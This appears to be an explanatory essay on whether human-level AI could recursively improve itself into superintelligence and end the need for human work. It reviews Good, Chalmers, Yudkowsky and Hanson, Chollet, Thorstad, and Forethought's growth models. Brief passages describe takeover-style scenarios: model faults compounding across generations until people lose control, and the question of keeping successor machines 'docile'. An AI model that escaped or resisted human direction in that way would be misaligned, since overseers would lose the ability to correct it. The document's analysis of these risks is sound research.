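# Whether a human-level AI could build its way to superintelligence and end the need for human work

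## The scenario and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can do. In a scenario that goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, such an AI would build a somewhat better successor, the successor would build a better one still, and after enough rounds the result would be superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people, and large organisations of people, across nearly all intellectual work. In the second half of the scenario, these systems run the farms, factories, building sites and clinics, and produce so much with so little human help that nobody has to work for a living.

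MacAskill and Moorhouse give a recent version of this scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this could give everyone a lifestyle "that today's billionaires would envy". Most of the paper covers what could go wrong along the way.

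The whole scenario depends on seven steps:

1. AI can do all of AI research, without human researchers.
2. Each generation's gains outrun the growing difficulty of the next improvement.
3. Chips, electricity and data suffice.
4. The gains are broad, so that AI gets better at the work that fills the economy and not only at tasks like speeding up code.
5. Intelligence becomes physical production: food, housing, care.
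6. The successors keep serving people.
7. The output reaches everyone, including people who own nothing.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Researchers define AGI at different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) defines it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do AI research, so an AGI by this definition would not automatically satisfy step 1. However, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are.

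Their bar for superintelligence is much higher. On virtually any problem, a superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on that problem alone with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, doesn't qualify because it can only play Go.

Self-improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The simplest is to scale up, using bigger models, more data and more computation. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, which together multiply effective computation by roughly ten. Even if no single model became smarter, enough computation would let millions or billions of human-level AIs run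 at once, each far faster than a person, and they find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They are less sure that money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough.

A new paradigm could also lead from human-level AI to superintelligence. Today's systems learn first by predicting huge amounts of human-made data, go through further training, and then mostly stop learning. Some other architecture or training method might need far less data or energy, but such a discovery is nearly impossible to forecast. Another possible route is for large groups of AIs to work together. A research institute can solve problems that no polymath could solve alone, and AGIs might divide labour in the same way, with the advantage that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. Human groups draw part of their strength from diversity, so it is unclear how much a group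 of near-identical AIs would gain from working together.

The remaining route in the report is recursive improvement, which takes several forms. AI can write better code or design better chips for its successor. It can also produce data for the successor to learn from, much as AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by training on games against itself. Groups of AIs can also specialise and reinvest the resources they save. The four routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others. A failure at step 1 or step 2 would therefore rule out a fast route to superintelligence but not a slower one.

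### When a research loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. It can be partial, as when an AI writes half the code for its successor, or full, when no human researcher is needed. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term only for the full version and write that it has not arrived and is not inevitable, though AI already speeds up the company's research. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk go further in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026). Both say that the singularity has begun, meaning the point at which machines start to accelerate their own evolution. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

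Much of the improvement from such a loop could be in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

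Whether this kind of progress is self-reinforcing depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. If a bakery hires one per cent more bakers and bakes 0.6 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.6. For AI, the elasticity that matters is the percentage change in new improvements when the level of efficiency already reached rises by one per cent.

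Suppose a laboratory's software has an efficiency of 100 and gains 50 points a year, or 50 per cent. Some years later, its efficiency has reached 400. If the elasticity is 0.5, the yearly gain has doubled to 100 points, but that is growth of only 25 per cent, and the growth rate will keep falling. If the elasticity is 1, the gain is 200 points and growth is still 50 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.5, the gain is 400 points, and growth has risen to 100 per cent a year and will keep rising.

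The first of these cases is the usual one in the history of technology. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more effort, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Chips are the standard example. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research.

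AI adds a second path by which past progress can help future progress. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a sum:

*d* + (*a* × *b*) > 1

Here *d* is the direct effect of past progress on new discoveries, *a* is the elasticity of discoveries to AI capability, and *b* is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In an invented example, *d* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, so the total is 0.9 and the process slows down. If *a* is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1 and the process speeds up.

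Above 1, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even when human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. The very rapid rise in capability that would follow is called an intelligence explosion, although Cunningham and colleagues use that phrase only for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

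Steps 1 and 2 are separate because a laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if its total stayed below 1, while one that still employed people could in principle exceed 1. The total can also change. For example, if a piece of low-level code already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, neither people nor AI can more than double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly makes the improvements it is good at finding, then stalls until it can help with the rest.

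### Inputs that cannot replace each other

Computing power, or compute, has three uses in AI development. Training compute makes a model. Experimental compute tests ideas, for instance by training twenty small models to see which of twenty learning methods works best. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering a customer or doing research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

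A laboratory with plenty of inference compute could run a million artificial researchers. How much they would get done depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with a baker's gas and electric ovens. Ovens and flour are complements, so a baker who buys ten times as many ovens but no more flour bakes hardly any more bread. Flour is then the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however much of everything else the baker adds.

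Bottlenecks can limit the benefit of even very large improvements. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures, each of which takes 50 units of compute, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the efficiency of the whole process slightly less than doubles.

Data poses the same kind of problem at step 3. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Simulations and AI-generated data may replace it, so that developers would be using compute in place of human writing. But in some experiments, models got worse when naively trained on their own output.

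### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if the first three steps hold, AI research might advance quickly while little else changes, because the loop requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, meaning skill at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster. Most of the economy relies on broad capabilities, such as running a hospital ward or settling a dispute between tenants, where nobody can score an attempt in seconds. An AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms and hardly improve at running a hospital ward. Narrow progress could also improve broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

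Telling these two outcomes apart requires a measure of capability. Researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one score. The research group Epoch AI set the scale by giving the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and the 2025 model GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale has no upper limit. When Epoch AI launched the index, five extra points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete.

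Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can inflate the score by tuning their models to do well on benchmarks. The index is also hard to apply to step 4 because it includes only tests that yield a score between 0 and 1, so it probably tracks narrow capabilities more closely than broad ones. Genewein and colleagues see a similar obstacle to self-improvement, because a system that improves by optimizing a score needs a good one, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level.

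### From intelligence to goods

Economists who model a world with AGI tend to assume step 5 rather than derive it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) the assumption is that machines will soon do any physical work as well as any cognitive work, which gives this equation for the economy's output:

*Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

*Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *K* ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* human labour, and *M* the machines that can do what labour does. The argument depends on adding *L* and *M*, which means that more machines can make up for any shortage of workers, so labour stops being a bottleneck. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that computers can control whatever equipment a job requires. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their report.

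Neither economic model requires superintelligence for the need for human work to end. Machines that match people at every task would be enough, if they were cheap and numerous enough. A superintelligence confined to data centres could also exist while people still laid bricks. Some delays would remain even with good robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains wherever research depends on long or expensive experiments, such as in drug development, and Anthropic makes the related point that extra intelligence cannot reveal what a medicine does over decades of use.

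Step 6 concerns the systems' goals. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Favaro and Clark describe one future in which models find new ways to prevent misalignment, and another in which the faults compound from one model to its successor, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In the second case, the systems might have enormous productive capacity that people could not direct.

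### Three meanings of "no need for work"

Step 7 is about who receives *Y*. The phrase "no need for work" is ambiguous here because it can mean three things, any of which can be true without the others: that output no longer requires human labour, that paid jobs are no longer available, or that people no longer depend on wages.

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) gives an exact test for whether an economy can maintain its output without human work: whatever it produces with workers and machines, it could produce at least as much with no workers and more machines. Many people could still have jobs in an economy that passes this test. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on, which likely includes producing food, shelter and energy, while people may keep some of the rest, such as arts and hospitality. Wages stay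 above zero because computation is never free. A hospital that would have to spend $60,000 a year on computation to replace a nurse has reason to pay a nurse up to that amount.

Average wages in the model are higher than before AGI. But they stop rising with output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and most income goes to the owners of computing power. People still have jobs, and those who own nothing still need them, although growth no longer requires anyone to work.

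Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant once a machine that replaces a worker costs less than the worker needs to stay alive. If a machine that replaces a nurse costs $3,000 a year and bare subsistence costs $8,000, no hospital that watches its costs will offer a wage that a person could live on. A few "nostalgic jobs" might survive, in which employers pay to have a human do the work. Most people could also lose their jobs while production still needed some labour, for example if it required one person in twenty and the other nineteen lacked the skills. In both cases, the unemployed would still need a wage. Korinek and Juelfs warn of mass misery unless people receive income some other way, through widely spread ownership of capital or through benefits.

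Some people can live without wages even without advanced technology. Pensioners already do, in an economy that runs on human labour and has plenty of vacancies. AGI might allow more people to live this way. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* suggests that a small share of a fast-growing output would be enough to support those whose labour had lost its value. Korinek and Juelfs describe how, as this kind of income rises, a person first works out of need, then by choice, and finally not at all. They propose that society release people from work gradually, starting with those who produce least and like their jobs least. Others might keep working for companionship or a structured day, even after the market wage for their work had fallen to zero.

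## I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), published several years before his best-known paper, he imagined someone building a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and setting it to work designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

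*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how people might build such a machine. Good thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He expected unemployment, because the main machines would design efficient robots for lesser work. He said machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but he thought the odds were against it.

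### The premises

It was Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, who gave the argument the form that later writers quote. An ultraintelligent machine, by his definition, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then has four premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
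3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He never states the fourth premise, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies it as implicit in what he wrote.

The second premise is hard to dispute, and the third follows from it by definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at every intellectual activity is also better at design. The first premise is more demanding than it looks, because Good's machine is already far above human level when the explosion begins. Good explains how to get there from human level in a single sentence, with no calculation. He writes that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but that if someone could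 build one, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent.

Good's most famous claim is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put the value of such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the £100 billion that another author had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes was worth to the world. But he added that the value might be negative. The 1965 argument leaves open the practical problem of how to make a machine docile and keep its successors docile.

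"Last invention" is also a weaker claim than the one in the 1959 lecture. If machines do all the inventing, people can stop inventing, but they would still have to do other work, such as baking bread. The robots in Good's 1962 essay would do that work, and he leaves their design to the machines.

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. He was wrong about the date, but his guesses about the design have held up much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, highly skilled with language, that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

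### When each step is smaller than the last

Even if every machine can design a better one, an explosion need not follow, because the improvements may shrink. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110. If the next gains are 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, each step covers half the remaining distance to 120, so the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many generations follow. If each machine is instead 10 per cent better than the one before, ability grows without limit, doubling about every seven generations.

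Gains that shrink with each generation can still add up without limit. For example, if each gain is 10 points divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any limit, but it takes 12,367 generations to get from 100 to 200.

| Generation | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | Gains of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
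| 5 | 119.4 | 123 | 161 |
| 10 | just under 120 | 129 | 259 |
| 25 | just under 120 | 138 | 1,083 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 145 | 11,739 |

Each machine designs a better one in all three columns, so Good's premises about design could all be true in every case, but only the last column looks like an explosion.

Even that column depends on how long each generation takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, 25 generations of steady 10 per cent gains would need more than 33 million years. Chalmers describes the opposite case, in which AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Here the halving series limits the total time instead of the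 ability. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits.

### The premise that Chalmers adds

Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument in three steps. First, AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist within centuries. AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, and superintelligence within further decades. He describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before the docility condition, but he discusses the values of such machines at length later in the paper.

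The second step requires an "extendible" method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limitation, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This part of the argument looks stronger now than in 2010, because developers use machine learning to make today's leading models.

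For the third step, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design something 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could design. This premise excludes the first two columns of the table, and Good's text contains no similar premise.

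The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means 100 times human ability, an AI that starts at human level would get there in 49 generations if each generation made the same 10 per cent gain over the last, or in seven if each made a 100 per cent gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a leading model can take three months or more. At three months per generation, 49 generations would take about twelve years and seven would take less than two.

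Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

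The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, for example, steady 10 per cent gains become equal steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, since "10 per cent more capable" has no definite meaning on it.

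Chalmers avoids the problem by removing intelligence from the argument. The argument then needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether the second ability does rise is a separate question for each ability, and he finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The doubt about step 4 of the scenario comes from this question.

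### One self-improving machine or many innovators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected the steps to grow because the machine would be working on its own intelligence. People have improved their tools and science for thousands of years, but the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed much the same. A "seed AI" would not have that limitation because it could rewrite its own methods of thinking, including the methods it uses for rewriting. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, defines seed AIs as systems whose main way of gaining intelligence is to improve themselves.

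In a post of 1 December 2008, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. The condition for acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues partly supports this, since growth is steady only when the total is exactly 1. But when the total is slightly below 1, growth slows only gradually. With a total of 0.9, software efficiency growing at 50 per cent a year would still be growing at about 40 per cent after it had risen tenfold.

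The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as a book. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many innovators who each improve some part and then sell, share or copy the parts. One of his contributions, *Dreams of Autarky*, criticises visions of the future in which a small unit makes everything it needs, because real economies have become increasingly interdependent.

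Suppose that AI developers worldwide make 1,000 useful improvements a year and that one laboratory makes 10 of them. If the laboratory becomes ten times more productive but works in isolation, it has 100 improvements to build on, while its rivals share 990. If it trades improvements with its rivals, it can build on all 1,090, but they also get some of its 100. Either way, it can't easily leave the rest of the world behind.

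Yudkowsky's counterexample was the human brain. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes without trading mental improvements with them, so an advance in thinking can stay with the group that has it. Hanson also thought growth could become very fast, since computer copies of human brains could speed up the whole economy enormously. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether an explosion would happen inside one project. That question matters more for who controls the result than for whether each improvement is smaller than the last.

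Neither described today's situation very well. According to the LessWrong entry, neural networks are likely to have a harder time improving themselves than a purpose-built seed AI, but the leading models are neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of learned numbers that nobody can edit like ordinary code. AI therefore helps to build its successors much as human researchers do, and that work depends on chips and electricity from outside, as Hanson would expect. However, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, which would mean that Hanson's many innovators could all work for the same company.

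### Intelligence and its environment

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, argues that intelligence always belongs to a particular body and environment, and is not a quantity inside a brain that can simply be increased. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Most of what a person can do comes from civilisation, meaning language, books, tools and other people, and no individual human has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If progress comes from the whole of civilisation, a better brain is only one input among many, and the others soon limit its effect.

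The best reply is that AI can start with what human civilisation has already produced. Models learn from a large part of what people have written, and they can use the same tools as people. Large numbers of them could also work together, so it may be wrong to compare AI with one isolated genius. Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not rely on general intelligence, also helps, because an AI that is good only at AI research could still build successors that are better at it.

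That environment is unusually favourable because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can change AI software and quickly observe the result. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against a narrow explosion in AI research than against the assumption that its benefits would quickly reach a hospital or a farm.

Chollet has also proposed a definition of intelligence that fits his view. Roughly, a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to master chess might not be very intelligent, however well it plays.

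### Diminishing returns and thin evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth assumptions. He argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it is caused by the problems rather than the people working on them.

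He may be right about this but wrong about the outcome. Chip makers kept up Moore's law by hiring ever more researchers. An automated laboratory could expand its workforce much faster, since every gain in efficiency lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The outcome then depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and early estimates of the return to research suggest that it might.

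Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence very weak. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we can infer little from it about the fortieth generation. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability are different. Chalmers can answer the second point by talking only about design ability. He can answer the first only in part, by noting that proportionality has to last for a limited number of generations, because he would still be inferring a lot about forty-nine generations from one.

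Thorstad also points out that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvements in performance. This counts against Good's guess that doubling the cost would turn a human-level machine into an ultraintelligent one. But the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every additional 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad would reply that defenders of the intelligence explosion still have to say which scale matters and why.

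He adds that fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing on the same pattern. He cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Chan and colleagues defend a more modest version, in which years of AI progress take months or less. Ending the need for human work may require even less, since it does not depend on superintelligence. If human-level ability is 100, improvements that stall at 120 might be enough, provided the ability extends to physical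 work.

### What only measurement can settle

Good's second and third premises follow from logic alone, but the only way to establish the first is to build the machine. The fourth premise and the proportionality thesis are about quantities: how large each improvement is compared with the last, how long it takes, and how far skill at AI research carries over to other work. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes a similar view. It treats Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence and calls it an open problem.

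AI companies hold much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and the different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. One measurement would not be enough, because all three columns of the table start with the same 10-point gain and diverge only later.

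Using public data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is below that threshold, at about 9 per cent per point, but they find ample evidence that it has risen recently. The 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

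## Forethought's model of AI software improving itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used data from the history of computing to estimate whether an automated workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of its research. They imagine an AI company where AI has replaced every human researcher and the stock of chips stays the same. Progress can then come only from software, which for them includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, prompting and the programs that developers build around a model. New software doesn't need a new factory, so a software intelligence explosion could be much faster than one that depended on better chips.

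### Why the outcome depends on one number

Eth and Davidson start with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows.

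If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

The return to research, *r*, puts this into a single number: how many times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *S* is the level of software and *E* is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units

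*S* = *E*^*r*

To double *S*, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because the number of AI researchers that the chips can run is proportional to *S*. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. For *r* = 1.2 this is about 0.89, and for *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.19. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The threshold is the same one that Cunningham and colleagues write as a sum, since the total in their sum comes to 2 − 1/*r* here, which is above 1 whenever *r* is.

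Small differences in *r* compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* stays at 1.2, then by the formula infinitely many doublings take just over nine months in total. If *r* stays at 0.8 instead, the tenth doubling alone takes nearly five months.

Software progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson work through an example in which *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think leading AI systems were improving at roughly this yearly rate when they wrote, counting better hardware and higher spending. In their example, though, the improvement would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

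### The evidence for *r*

*r* can be estimated from human research, since nobody can observe a fully automated laboratory yet, by counting how many times software became twice as efficient each time the total amount of human research doubled. Epoch AI estimates *r* at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for other fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how little data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

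These figures concern efficiency, but software progress also makes AI able to do new things. Eth and Davidson think that this could double *r*, and that improvements made after a model's main training could double it again. Their best guess for recent AI software is therefore between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and the automated laboratory would not. (How much this matters is the subject of a separate dispute.)

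Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the corrections one at a time in August 2025, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Correction | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: the estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 |
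| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to invent new algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| By 2030, developers will have found many of the easier improvements (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The result exceeds 1 by less than the uncertainty in any of these steps. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the experiments are right, the same corrections give a result of about 1.0, which is the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate.

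Forethought also estimates *r* without the speculative step of converting capability into efficiency. Counting only how efficiently a model runs, it gets a value between 1 and 2. This supports the case for self-accelerating progress less than it seems to, because the estimate leaves out the corrections for fixed hardware, which cut the main estimate by more than half.

### The initial jump

Replacing the human researchers with AI would speed up progress even before any further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that each researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which means 900 times as much thinking. In their simple economic model, the extra researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times faster, or 15 times in all. The gain is far smaller than 900 times because 30 times as many researchers would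 often duplicate each other's work, and even very fast thinkers have to wait for experiments.

Other methods gave widely varying estimates. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times faster on average when asked directly, and 28 times faster when asked to estimate each source of speed-up separately. Interviews about how much less people would achieve with a tenth of the compute led to an estimate of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their median is lower than most of these estimates because they reason that weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

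The same limits on large workforces change the formula for doubling times. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 23 per cent faster, whereas in the simple formula it makes progress twice as fast. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but progress above it accelerates much more gently. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling is about 3 per cent shorter than the last, compared with 11 per cent under the simple formula. Even at *r* = 2.5, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles.

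### How far software could improve

No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much software could improve before then by comparing AI with human learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 basic computing operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 over a lifetime of learning, so AI training might become ten thousand times more efficient before it matched a person. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for anything between a hundredfold and a millionfold improvement.

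Human learning is probably well short of the limit too. A brain has around 10^14 connections but only about a billion moments of learning in 30 years, which is far too little experience for its size by the standards developers use for language models. Much of that experience has nothing to do with a person's job, and evolution had to work with slow signals and local changes to connections. Davidson and Houlden make a rough estimate for each of these limitations and find room for another four to ten orders of magnitude of improvement.

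Together, these gains total 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year. Davidson and Houlden call this total the most uncertain input in the model. It would far exceed any gain on record. The training efficiency for a model like GPT-2 improved about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch AI's data contain no examples of much bigger gains.

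In the model, *r* falls in a straight line as software covers this distance. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way through, so on the median assumptions most of the remaining progress happens while the pace is slowing. Progress could still be very fast, because it would be slowing from a pace about eight times today's.

### Waiting for the next model to train

If each generation of AI researchers has to wait months for the next one to finish training, training time seems to set a hard limit on how fast AI can improve itself, however quickly the researchers think of improvements.

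Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If AI makes a two-month training run 30 times more efficient, the developer could finish it in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Some improvements, such as better prompting or tools around the model, need little or no retraining. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

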